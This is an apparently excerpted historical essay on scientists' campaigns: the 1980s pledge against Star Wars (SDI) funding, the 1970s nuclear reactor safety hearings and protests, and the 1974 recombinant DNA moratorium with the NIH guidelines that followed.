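In 1984 Garwin and Bethe, with colleagues, published another technical critique in *Scientific American*. *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* argued that the programme was unlikely ever to protect the whole country and would greatly expand the arms race. Computer scientists also objected to the programme. David Parnas, who resigned from a $1,000-a-day SDI advisory panel in 1985, thought nobody could write software for such a system that would be trustworthy the first time it was needed. According to Slayton's *Disciplining Technopolitics*, physicists analysed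 idealised systems, while computer experts analysed complex and faulty ones and appealed to common sense.

In early 1985 the programme's Office of Innovative Science and Technology began recruiting academic researchers. It soon received about 3,000 inquiries, and its briefing document called the response "immediate and overwhelming". The office's director, James Ionson, said that academic participation would give the programme prestige and credibility, and might make Congress more generous. Paul Gray, the president of MIT, objected to this in his commencement speech that June. "This university will not be so used," he said, as Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* reported.

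Two young Cornell physicists, Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright, had started a campaign against SDI grants in May. John Kogut and Michael Weissman led a similar effort at the University of Illinois, and the two groups combined their petitions. Thomsen (2018), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, reprints the text. It made three arguments:

- A defence reliable enough to protect the population was not technically feasible, and a weaker one would escalate the arms race.
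- SDI money was more likely than other funding to restrict academic freedom, because successful unclassified projects might become classified.
- Researchers who took part would lend their universities' names to "a program of dubious scientific validity" and so make it easier to sell to Congress.

The signers therefore promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". Organisers of the 4 March 1969 stoppage had asked scientists to give up a day's work, whereas this pledge had no end date and applied only to SDI funding.

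By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by September 1985. *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reports that 42 of 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics at Princeton had signed by October 1985, as had 25 of 42 mathematicians.

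Engineers were less united. Physics Today reported that the head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty there had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Scientists at government and industrial laboratories could not easily sign the pledge to refuse SDI work, since refusing it might have meant resigning. About 2,100 of them instead sent Congress a letter urging it to limit SDI to exploratory research.

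### What physicists thought of SDI

A petition cannot show what a profession thinks, because it leaves out people who disagree with it or dislike petitions. To find out what physicists thought, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for a poll by Peter D. Hart Research Associates. The firm telephoned 549 physicists picked at random from the 1985 directory of the American Physical Society, the main professional body.

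| Question | Against SDI (%) | For SDI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is SDI a step in the wrong direction or the right one? | 54 | 29 |
| Should the United States deploy SDI systems? | 62 | 23 |
| Should it test them? | 49 | 43 |
| Should it do basic laboratory research on them? | 21 | 77 |

The result on testing is too close to call with a sample of this size, but the others are clear. Two-thirds of the physicists also thought SDI probably could not defend the whole population. General hostility to Reagan does not seem to explain these views, as 47 percent approved of his performance and 50 percent disapproved.

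The pledge's organisers were right that most physicists opposed a missile shield. But more than three-quarters favoured basic laboratory research on SDI, and the pledge asked them to refuse SDI research. Some signers may have supported the research but not wanted to do it for that sponsor. Even so, the signatures do not represent the profession's view of SDI research.

Another poll gave far more lopsided figures. William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, wrote to all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences who lived in the United States. Of the 530 who replied, 461 opposed SDI and 20 supported it. But Shurcliff's letter began by calling SDI "doomed to failure", and he planned to use the results to persuade Congress to cut the programme. Members who agreed with him had a good reason to reply, while those who disagreed may well have thrown the letter away. The 461 opponents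 were 31 percent of everyone he wrote to, and the poll is almost no evidence of what the 975 who did not reply thought. The sponsor of Hart's poll was no more neutral than Shurcliff, but it could not choose who answered the telephone.

### Did the refusals slow the programme?

The pledge could have hurt SDI by depriving it of good researchers, but there is little sign that it did. *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of the activist magazine *Science for the People*, reports that SDI funding for universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, the pledge's most successful year (both figures in 1982 dollars). Funding fell to $101.3 million in 1987, but Congress was by then holding back the whole programme, so the fall is weak evidence that fewer scientists were willing to take part.

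Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, said very little of the program's research was basic anyway. He had an interest in playing down the pledge, but the budgets support his claim. Universities received only a few percent of the money, and most of the rest went to companies and government laboratories, which the pledge barely affected.

Many signers of the pledge to refuse SDI money gave up nothing. The astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar and the particle theorist Steven Weinberg, for example, were unlikely to have done SDI research anyway. But others did make a sacrifice. Ronald Probstein, a missile expert at MIT, turned down SDI money although other funding was scarce. Harrison Barrett of the University of Arizona moved away from optical computing, which he had worked on for 20 years, because the military was increasingly interested in it. Ionson had wanted the country's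 "most brilliant minds", but when many of them refused, he said that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. The pledge changed how some scientists ran their research, but other researchers took the contracts.

A better case for the pledge is that it denied SDI the academic endorsement that Ionson had hoped to show Congress. In 1985 the programme's director, General James Abrahamson, dismissed the opponents as a few diehards. By the autumn of 1986 he admitted that the people signing up scientists were "having a lot of impact", and that he would have liked many of the signers on his side. An SDI spokesman told Science for the People in October 1987 that there had been "absolutely no impact", but officials do not usually concede that their critics are having an effect, so Abrahamson's admission deserves some weight.

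The pledge's effect on Congress is harder to establish. Reagan proposed $5.7 billion for SDI in 1988, and Congress tried to cut about $2 billion. A congressional aide who worked on the subject could not separate the pledge from other criticism by scientists, but said "it all adds up". Other explanations for the attempted cut are at least as good. Democrats had won control of the Senate in November 1986, and a 1985 law had put pressure on Congress to reduce the deficit. Senators Bennett Johnston and William Proxmire had also published a report based on interviews with more than 60 SDI researchers. It found that a defence built in the near future would stop at most 16 percent of Soviet warheads.

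The American Physical Society released its own study in April 1987. A panel led by Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories had spent more than a year examining directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and particle beams. It concluded that scientists would need at least another decade of intensive research just to find out whether these weapons could provide an effective defence. Its claim was narrower than the pledge's, since the panel did not say that a defence was impossible or that anyone should refuse to work on it. But it was harder to dismiss as politics. The study gave a reason for scepticism to people like Arno Penzias, a Nobel prizewinner at Bell Laboratories, who had declined to sign a statement against SDI because he thought scientists should wait for the evidence.

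The public heard much less about the pledge than Congress did. When Gronlund spoke to nearly 300 peace activists in Texas, fewer than half had heard of it. A CBS News and New York Times survey in November 1985 found that 58 percent of Americans thought a Star Wars system could work. SDI had no equivalent of the opposition in the Chicago suburbs, because nobody was proposing to put a weapon near anyone's home.

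Slayton's *Discursive Choices* argues that the boycott's organisers chose language that advanced their challenge to military research at universities, while still presenting themselves in ways that fitted existing institutions. The changes at universities were modest. Physics Today reported that Cornell began requiring researchers who applied to SDI to state that the university did not allow classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. The faculty at Tufts voted against SDI research on campus, but the administration did not enforce the resolution. Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* reports that members of the American Mathematical Society voted by 57 percent to lend the programme no support. Meanwhile the Pentagon's total funding for universities kept rising.

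### The academic-freedom objection

Some critics of SDI also disliked the pledge. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina (1987) had deep concerns about the programme but thought it dangerous for professors to press colleagues over who funded their research. Academics constantly judge one another's work for jobs, grants and publication. Ruina feared that if they also judged whose cause was just, political pressure would influence research that should depend on academic merit.

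Siekevitz, in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, answered that politics was already present because an administration and Congress had decided to offer the money, and that scientists should be free to resist that pressure and to tell others they were doing so. Siekevitz also argued that the danger of nuclear war outweighed any harm to academic life. This second argument is weaker because it assumes that SDI would make war more likely, which was itself in dispute, and because it would justify almost any pressure on colleagues.

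Ruina's complaint loses much of its force because the organisers relied on a pledge, which bound only the people who signed it. Some opponents at Cornell had first wanted the university to ban SDI research. A Cornell vice-president believed they dropped the idea because making research depend on political and moral judgements would be an administrative nightmare and set a dangerous precedent. Francis Low, the provost of MIT, similarly said that academic freedom let professors both criticise SDI and work on it.

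Ruina's worry remains reasonable for junior researchers. A graduate student might have found it hard to take an SDI grant, or even to decline to sign, if their adviser and most of their department had signed. But the more direct threats came from defence officials. In 1985 the director of an Army laboratory at the University of Illinois ordered an end to its work with scientists who had publicly opposed SDI, but withdrew the order after heavy criticism. The next year Donald Hicks, who ran the Pentagon's research contracts, said that professors were free to speak out and that he was "also free not to give the money". The Pentagon said that Hicks was not describing official policy.

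### What became of SDI

SDI never produced the shield Reagan had described. By 1987 the Pentagon was planning a first stage that would stop only some of the warheads in a Soviet attack, to make such an attack less tempting. That year Congress held SDI's tests to a strict reading of the ABM Treaty, which banned the testing of space-based defences. The earlier campaign may therefore have restrained SDI more than the pledge did, through a treaty signed 11 years before the programme began.

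After the Cold War ended, President George H. W. Bush redirected the programme towards defending against small or accidental attacks. The Clinton administration renamed it in 1993 and shifted its focus to shorter-range missiles. By then the government had spent roughly $30 billion. The collapse of the Soviet Union, the cost and the technical difficulties are enough to explain these changes, and the pledge probably made little difference.

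Physicists' arguments did not permanently settle the debate over missile defence. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and began placing interceptors in Alaska and California in 2004 to defend against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a much larger national defence, later named Golden Dome, which would again include interceptors in space.

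## Scientists in the nuclear power hearings of the 1970s

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which MIT professors had founded during the protests of 1969, turned to nuclear power in 1971. American utilities had by then ordered dozens of large reactors, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and licensed them. The Union intervened in the AEC's hearings, where it could cross-examine witnesses, and challenged the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown. It won a somewhat stricter safety rule and helped damage the AEC's reputation. Reactor orders collapsed soon afterwards, but mostly for other reasons.

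Protest had already stopped a few plants. In 1963 and 1964, citizens helped defeat plans for one reactor in the middle of New York City and another near California's San Andreas fault, according to *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1962*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975.

Intervening in hearings also let critics put pressure on utilities, because delay was expensive. In the late 1960s utilities resisted paying for equipment to cool the hot water that their plants discharged into rivers. By 1971 most new inland plants included it, because utilities had found that lawsuits, postponements and bad publicity were worse than the cost of cooling towers.

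### How a reactor could melt

The dispute concerned a loss-of-coolant accident, which would unfold roughly as follows:

1. Water normally carries heat away from the uranium fuel, which sits in long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy called cladding.
2. A large pipe breaks. The hot, pressurised water turns to steam and rushes out.
3. The nuclear chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel continues to produce heat.
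4. The emergency core cooling system pumps in replacement water.
5. If the water arrives late, the cladding overheats. It can swell and block the gaps that water needs to flow through. It also reacts with steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat and makes the metal brittle enough to shatter.
6. If the core still gets no water, the fuel melts. It could then burn through the steel reactor vessel and the concrete floor below.

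Engineers had relied on the containment building around the reactor to hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. In October 1967 an AEC task force accepted that a melted core in one of the new, larger reactors might break through the containment. Public safety then depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a working reactor.

### Test results the AEC tried to keep quiet

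In late 1970, engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho drained a small, electrically heated model of a reactor and injected emergency cooling water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 percent of the water left through a broken pipe without reaching the core. The model was crude, with a core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and one cooling loop where commercial reactors had at least two. But the engineers had not expected the failure, and that cast doubt on the calculations behind real reactors.

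Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory also found that the cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Manufacturers had said it would survive as long as the core stayed below 2,700°F.

*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes how the AEC tried to keep these results from the public, and for a time even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The *Washington Post* reported the Idaho tests on 26 May 1971. On 19 June the AEC issued interim criteria requiring utilities to show that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F in an accident. The AEC did not wait for its task force to finish studying the problem, partly to reassure the licensing boards.

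The Union published its first report in July, so the report cannot have caused the 2,300°F limit. The Union warned that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" and called for a halt to new operating licences. According to Walker, the report contained no new information but explained the problem in terms journalists could easily grasp. Three months later, in a second report, the Union called the new limit too high and the computer models inadequate. William Cottrell, who ran the nuclear safety programme at Oak Ridge, told the AEC privately that his staff shared some of these doubts.

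### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

In November 1971 the AEC announced a national hearing on the criteria, hoping to stop critics from raising the same questions at one plant after another. Local licensing boards were already taking those questions seriously. At the hearing on the Indian Point 2 reactor, north of New York City, the critics' lawyer brought in Daniel Ford, who co-wrote the Union's second report, to help question witnesses, according to a transcript published by the NRC. That December the board said it knew too little about emergency cooling to grant a licence.

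The national hearing opened on 27 January 1972. About 60 citizens' groups and individuals took part as the Consolidated National Intervenors. They faced the AEC's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers and a group of utilities before a board of AEC employees. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) describes the Union as the coalition's "technical arm". Henry Kendall was an MIT physicist who later won a Nobel Prize.

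The Union had no reactor to test, so it relied on the government's experiments and the doubts of experts familiar with them. Some members of the AEC's task force thought the computer programs were unreliable on key safety questions. Two AEC specialists, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had raised similar doubts in a June 1971 internal memo, which the critics used at the hearing. The critics also accused the AEC of silencing a staff witness who disagreed with its position, according to Wellock's *The Origins of the Reactor Safety Study* (2021).

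In a January letter, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, the AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1972) said it would give public advice only in written consensus reports. Critics therefore could not cross-examine its members about their disagreements.

The hearing took 125 days, spread over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to the Federal Register. Ford and Kendall called it a watershed because no earlier public hearing had let outsiders investigate how the AEC made its safety policy.

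Critics had much less scope in hearings on individual plants. A court ruling published by Justia describes one case in which they raised 31 safety objections. The licensing board rejected 17 and scheduled one for a hearing. Critics dropped three, and the board treated the rest as challenges to the AEC's general rules, which it could not decide itself.

### What the final rule changed

The AEC adopted its final rule on 28 December 1973. The table lists the maximum temperatures allowed in calculations for a hypothetical accident, which are far above those in normal operation.

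| Requirement | Interim criteria, June 1971 | Final rule, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak cladding temperature | 2,300°F (1,260°C) | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Oxidation of the cladding | No separate numerical limit | At most 17 percent of its thickness at any point |
| Cladding that reacts with water or steam | At most 1 percent | At most 1 percent |
| Swelling and bursting of the cladding | Calculations could leave it out | Calculations had to include it wherever they predicted it |

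A utility that could not meet the limits had to improve its cooling system or run the reactor at lower power. *Book Review*, a LessWrong review of Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*, reports that existing plants needed expensive upgrades and that one older reactor, Indian Point 1, had to close.

The Union deserves much credit for exposing the AEC's internal disagreements, but less for the rule. An AEC staff document held by the NRC bases the 2,200°F limit on experiments with brittle cladding and says that staff testimony in October 1972 had foreshadowed the changes. Government laboratories had raised the problem before the Union did, and the advisory committee had insisted that the 1971 criteria were only temporary. The AEC would probably have tightened them eventually, but the hearing made it harder to delay or to ignore the dissenting engineers.

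The critics did not get the licensing moratorium they wanted. In 1973 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued to shut down plants licensed under the interim criteria, but the plants stayed open (case summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter).

### Gofman and Tamplin's challenge on radiation

A separate dispute concerned the small amounts of radiation that reactors release in normal operation. The AEC's annual limits were 0.5 rem for an individual member of the public and an average of 0.17 rem for large populations. In October 1969, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at the AEC-funded Livermore laboratory, argued that these limits were far too high. *Low dose radiation and cancer* (Gofman and Tamplin, 1970) called for a tenfold cut in the population limit. Gofman and Tamplin estimated that if everyone in the country received 0.17 rem a year, 17,000 more people would get cancer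 annually, a figure they later raised to 32,000.

Like Linus Pauling in the fallout debate, they assumed that even small doses did harm. Their first estimate implies about one cancer for every 2,000 people who each receive one rem, which is close to what radiation regulators assume today. Their assumption that the whole population could receive the limit was weaker. In 1968 most plants released less than 1 percent of the radioactive gases and less than 3 percent of the radioactive liquids that the AEC allowed.

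In June 1971 the AEC proposed design objectives that cut permissible releases by a factor of about 100. According to the NRC's history, the AEC did so partly to reassure the public and undercut its critics, although most radiation experts thought Gofman and Tamplin had exaggerated the danger. This is good evidence that the two scientists influenced the rule. The AEC had also faced pressure from Minnesota, which demanded similarly low releases from one plant in May 1969, before Gofman and Tamplin spoke out.

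The health benefit was probably small, because most plants were already far below the old limits, but the principle behind the new rule had wider effects. The National Academies' *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) explains that keeping releases "as low as practicable" implies that no dose is harmless. *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*, a journal article critical of Gofman and Tamplin's science, still credits the two with an essential role in persuading regulators to adopt that assumption.

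### The break-up of the AEC

Critics had long complained that an agency promoting nuclear power should not also regulate it. Several events made the complaint more persuasive. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and in July 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". In 1972 the agency abandoned its plan to bury radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine, after the state's geologist and others questioned the site. During the core-cooling hearing, even members of the AEC's usually friendly congressional committee expressed interest in breaking up the agency.

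The final push to split the Atomic Energy Commission came from people who wanted more reactors. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for a separate agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably speed it up. Congress split the commission in 1974, giving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a new energy agency.

Scientists and environmentalists had helped discredit the AEC, and its split gave them the independent regulator they had asked for. But the White House and some members of Congress had been considering larger reorganisations of energy policy since at least 1971, so the AEC might well have disappeared without the hearings. The critics probably influenced the timing, and the case for separating regulation from promotion, more than the decision to reorganise.

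### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC had also tried to answer its critics by calculating how likely a serious accident was. In 1957 it had published a worst-case estimate of 3,400 deaths, and an unpublished update in 1965 raised the figure to 45,000. Neither study gave a convincing probability. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to produce one.

Rasmussen's team drew diagrams of how failures of pumps, valves and other parts could combine to cause an accident, and estimated the chance of each failure. The final report, published in October 1975, concluded that nuclear power was much less dangerous than fires, dam failures or air crashes.

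Critics attacked the study before it was finished. Gruss (1974) reported in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* that the Union and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, thought the draft seriously underestimated the hazards. Other reviewers complained that it left out many ways an accident could happen. The draft's summary also compared well-measured risks, such as air crashes, with very uncertain estimates for reactors.

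In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of that summary. The critics had helped keep attention on the study's flaws, but the more direct cause was a 1978 review by an outside panel that the NRC had appointed, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. The panel approved of the general method but found that the study had understated its uncertainties.

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood the problem and reduced the flow of emergency water, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radiation escaped. The Union and the AEC had spent years arguing about the risk of a large pipe breaking, but Rasmussen's study had found that small leaks and human error were more important. It had put the chance of a serious accident at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, far above the one in a million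 that regulators had assumed. After the accident, the NRC began to use the study's findings in its rules.

### Site occupation at Seabrook

The Clamshell Alliance, founded in 1976 to oppose a nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, relied on direct action. About 2,000 people occupied the construction site on 30 April 1977, and police arrested 1,414 of them. The state held many in jails and National Guard armouries for up to 12 days, then released the last 550 without bail because of the cost of holding them. The arrests drew far more attention than a technical hearing could, and groups elsewhere copied the alliance's methods.

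The occupation did not stop the plant. The owners cancelled one of the two planned reactors in 1984, mainly for financial reasons, and the other began commercial operation in 1990. Much of the final delay came from a dispute over evacuation planning. The NRC had strengthened its planning rules after Three Mile Island, and Massachusetts, whose border is close to the plant, refused to take part.

A similar refusal by state and county officials decided the outcome at Shoreham, on Long Island, where police had arrested 571 demonstrators in 1979. The plant cost about $6 billion and closed in 1989 without selling electricity commercially. Protest may have encouraged the officials, but they could block the plant because the licensing rules required a workable plan.

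### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

New reactor orders almost stopped in 1975, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The Seabrook occupation and the Three Mile Island accident came too late to explain this collapse, although the accident made a recovery much less likely and led to new requirements for plants under construction.

Slower growth in demand better explains why utilities cancelled nuclear plants. Electricity use had been doubling about every ten years, and utilities had ordered plants assuming this would continue. After the oil crisis, growth fell by more than half. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, which suggests that much of the problem was not specific to nuclear power.

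Construction costs were rising too. Manufacturers had sold some early plants at a loss to attract customers, then scaled up their designs before they had much experience with the smaller ones. *Book Review* describes regulators ordering repeated changes to half-built plants, including 64 at one reactor by 1976. Critics were responsible for some of this, but regulators were also discovering real problems in large, unfamiliar machines, almost all of which had different designs.

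High interest rates made every delay more expensive, so the same intervention could do far more damage to a project in 1980 than in 1970. Suppose a utility borrows $100 million at the end of each year for ten years to build a plant. When construction ends, it owes about $1.26 billion at 5 percent interest, or about $2.03 billion at 15 percent. Waiting two more years for a licence adds about $130 million at 5 percent and $650 million at 15 percent.

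Activism was probably a secondary cause of the slowdown in nuclear power. It contributed to delays and stricter rules, which mattered more because utilities already had too many plants on order and were paying more to borrow. Nobody has cleanly separated the extra cost due to activism from what regulators would have imposed anyway.

### Deaths from fossil fuels

Limiting nuclear power may have caused deaths if utilities burned more coal instead. Published estimates put deaths from coal-fired electricity, mostly from air pollution, at roughly 25 per terawatt-hour, and deaths from nuclear power at well under one, including accidents. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 80 percent of the time produces about seven terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would kill about 175 people a year.

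One reply is that the campaigners are responsible only for the plants they stopped. Many of the cancelled reactors were planned for demand that never appeared. The critics of core cooling had also asked for better safety systems, not more coal.

But even a modest safety rule can do harm. The 1971 criteria were expected to reduce power by between 2 and 8 percent at some reactors. If coal replaced 5 percent of the output of the reactor in the example, about nine more people would die each year. Even if the rule prevented every meltdown, it would save only about one life every five years at that reactor, assuming that the chance of a meltdown would otherwise be one in 17,000 each year, as Rasmussen estimated, and that each meltdown would kill 3,400 people, as in the AEC's 1957 worst case.

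This calculation omits an important benefit of safety rules. A disaster at one reactor might have led the government to close many others, and coal would then have replaced much more nuclear power. The AEC also expected the power cuts to be temporary, and in 1971 nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk. These points make the core-cooling rule defensible. The objection is harder to answer in the case of Seabrook, where the protesters wanted no plant at all.

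### The rules in 2026

The 2,200°F limit was still in force in July 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The NRC has allowed other methods of calculating whether cooling would work since 1988, when it issued *Emergency Core Cooling Systems; Revisions to Acceptance Criteria*. In 2014 it proposed a broader revision of the cladding criteria. In 2022 Ralph Meyer petitioned it to remove the temperature and oxidation limits, according to an NRC notice.

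Other parts of the 1970s settlement are under more pressure. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which tells the NRC to license reactors faster. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the commission to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. That moves the commission back towards the combined role of promoter and regulator that Congress tried to end in 1974.

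In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping its 50-year-old principle of minimising people's exposure to radiation, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). In September it proposed a wider overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight. In October it completed the first major reactor rule under the order. The rule lets companies support their applications with data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has tested. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) says that applicants must still meet the NRC's safety requirements and identify any differences between the test reactor and the one they want to build.

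## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the NIH guidelines

In July 1974 eleven molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to join them in postponing certain experiments with recombinant DNA. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. Two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued safety rules that grew out of the biologists' proposals. It began relaxing them in 1978, as biologists came to think the danger was much smaller than they had feared.

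### The experiment that Berg gave up

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. In 1970 he and a graduate student, Janet Mertz, planned to join the virus's DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. They would then put the combined DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, which would copy the virus's genes as it multiplied.

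Mertz described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, the cancer researcher Robert Pollack, was alarmed because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, so the altered bacteria might spread cancer-causing genes from person to person if they escaped. Nobody knew how likely this was. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) noted that millions of people had received SV40 in contaminated polio vaccine in the 1950s without any known harm. But they had received only the virus, and nobody had tested gut bacteria that carried its genes.

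Mertz abandoned the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that she was already uneasy about the prospect of genetically engineering people. Berg at first saw no real danger, but he suspended the work that winter. By then his laboratory had joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid in a test tube, but nobody there put the combined DNA into a living cell.

In 1972 Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, found a much simpler way of joining DNA. The next year Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the method to combine bacterial plasmids and copy them in *E. coli*. Berg's group had been close to doing something similar with SV40. Its caution stopped that one experiment but gave other laboratories an opening to develop the technique with DNA that seemed less dangerous.

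### From the Gordon Conference to the Berg letter

Boyer announced the results in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of small scientific meetings. Several participants were worried, and the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences asking for an expert panel on the hazards. *Science* published their letter that September. The Academy eventually asked Berg to lead the panel.

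By then Boyer and Cohen, working with another of Berg's students, had copied frog DNA in bacteria, and other researchers were asking for plasmids for their own experiments. Some planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he recalled in Time's *Doomsday* that he "was really shocked."

Berg's committee met at MIT in April 1974, and its letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), the eleven signers asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

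- Type 1: making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. This type also included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics.
- Type 2: joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

The letter asked only for careful thought about experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked the NIH to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The signers admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

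Unlike many signers of the later Star Wars pledge, the signers of the Berg letter gave up experiments that they or their closest colleagues wanted to do. Boyer and Cohen signed, as did David Baltimore of MIT, who put aside some of his polio research.

### The Asilomar conference

The international meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a presidential bioethics commission, reports that the organisers invited about 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States. Sixteen reporters attended on the condition that they published nothing until the meeting was over. Nearly everyone else, apart from a few lawyers, was a molecular biologist.

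The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who had taught Mertz and belonged to a branch of Science for the People. He proposed discussing eugenics and who should control the research, and they did not invite him. Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and the military use of the technique.

Patents were not on the agenda either. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety talks. Most researchers in the field learned of it only after the conference.

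The participants found it hard to agree because they could not measure the risks. On the last evening, lawyers warned them they could be personally liable for accidents. Berg recalled in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) that this "put the fear of God into the audience". One of the lawyers, Alex Capron, also told them they were not competent to weigh the risks of experiments against the benefits, because that was a decision for society. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and nearly everyone accepted it the next morning.

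*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended ending the moratorium for most experiments. Researchers would match their precautions to the estimated risk, starting strictly and relaxing them as knowledge improved. Experiments with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs would still have to wait. Berg and colleagues also encouraged researchers to breed bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which they expected to make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude".

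The NIH's new advisory committee met on the day the conference ended and adopted the draft statement as its interim rules. This is unusually direct evidence that a campaign by scientists caused a government decision. The NIH had no plan to write rules before scientists asked for them, though it would probably have written some eventually even without the Berg letter.

### Containment levels

The final guidelines, issued on 23 June 1976, were stricter than the Asilomar statement, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They combined physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory, with biological containment, which makes them unlikely to survive outside it. Each permitted experiment with *E. coli* required a level of both.

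| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practice for handling microbes |
| P2 | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that could spray droplets into the air |
| P3 | As P2, with lower air pressure than in the rest of the building, so that air flows inwards |
| P4 | An isolated facility with air locks, showers, and treatment of air and waste |
| EK1 | K12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the human gut |
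| EK2 | A weakened strain or plasmid; in tests, no more than about one in 100 million bacteria may keep the added DNA alive outside special laboratory conditions |
| EK3 | As EK2, with the weakness confirmed by tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

Berg's original plan shows how the system worked:

1. The guidelines banned work with DNA from the more dangerous tumour viruses. The National Cancer Institute classed SV40 as low risk, so researchers could use it.
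2. Putting DNA from an animal virus into *E. coli* required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.
3. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval. That left P4 with EK2, and few P4 laboratories existed.
4. Researchers might then isolate bacteria that all carried the same piece of the virus and show that the piece contained no harmful genes. If so, they could continue at P3 with EK2.

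The guidelines required only P2 physical containment and EK1 biological containment for most experiments that put plant DNA into *E. coli*. They also banned the release of any organism containing recombinant DNA, as well as some experiments that could make a disease harder to treat with drugs.

### How the rules reached the bench

The rules applied immediately to the NIH's own laboratories, grant holders and contractors (NIH, 1976). Grant applicants had to estimate the hazards of each experiment and state the precautions. Their universities had to set up biohazard committees, later called institutional biosafety committees, which could inspect laboratories and certify that they met the required level. Scientists reviewing applications for the NIH then checked the applicants' judgement and could refer disagreements to the advisory committee.

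The researcher also had to train laboratory staff and report accidents or serious illnesses. The guidelines recommended that published papers describe the containment used. These provisions made safety part of the paperwork for getting funding and publishing results, and researchers already had strong reasons to do that paperwork properly.

The advisory committee, later known as the RAC, also reviewed new bacteria and plasmids before the NIH director certified them. By January 1977 the director had certified one weakened *E. coli* strain, χ1776, for use with either of two plasmids, and one weakened virus that infects bacteria.

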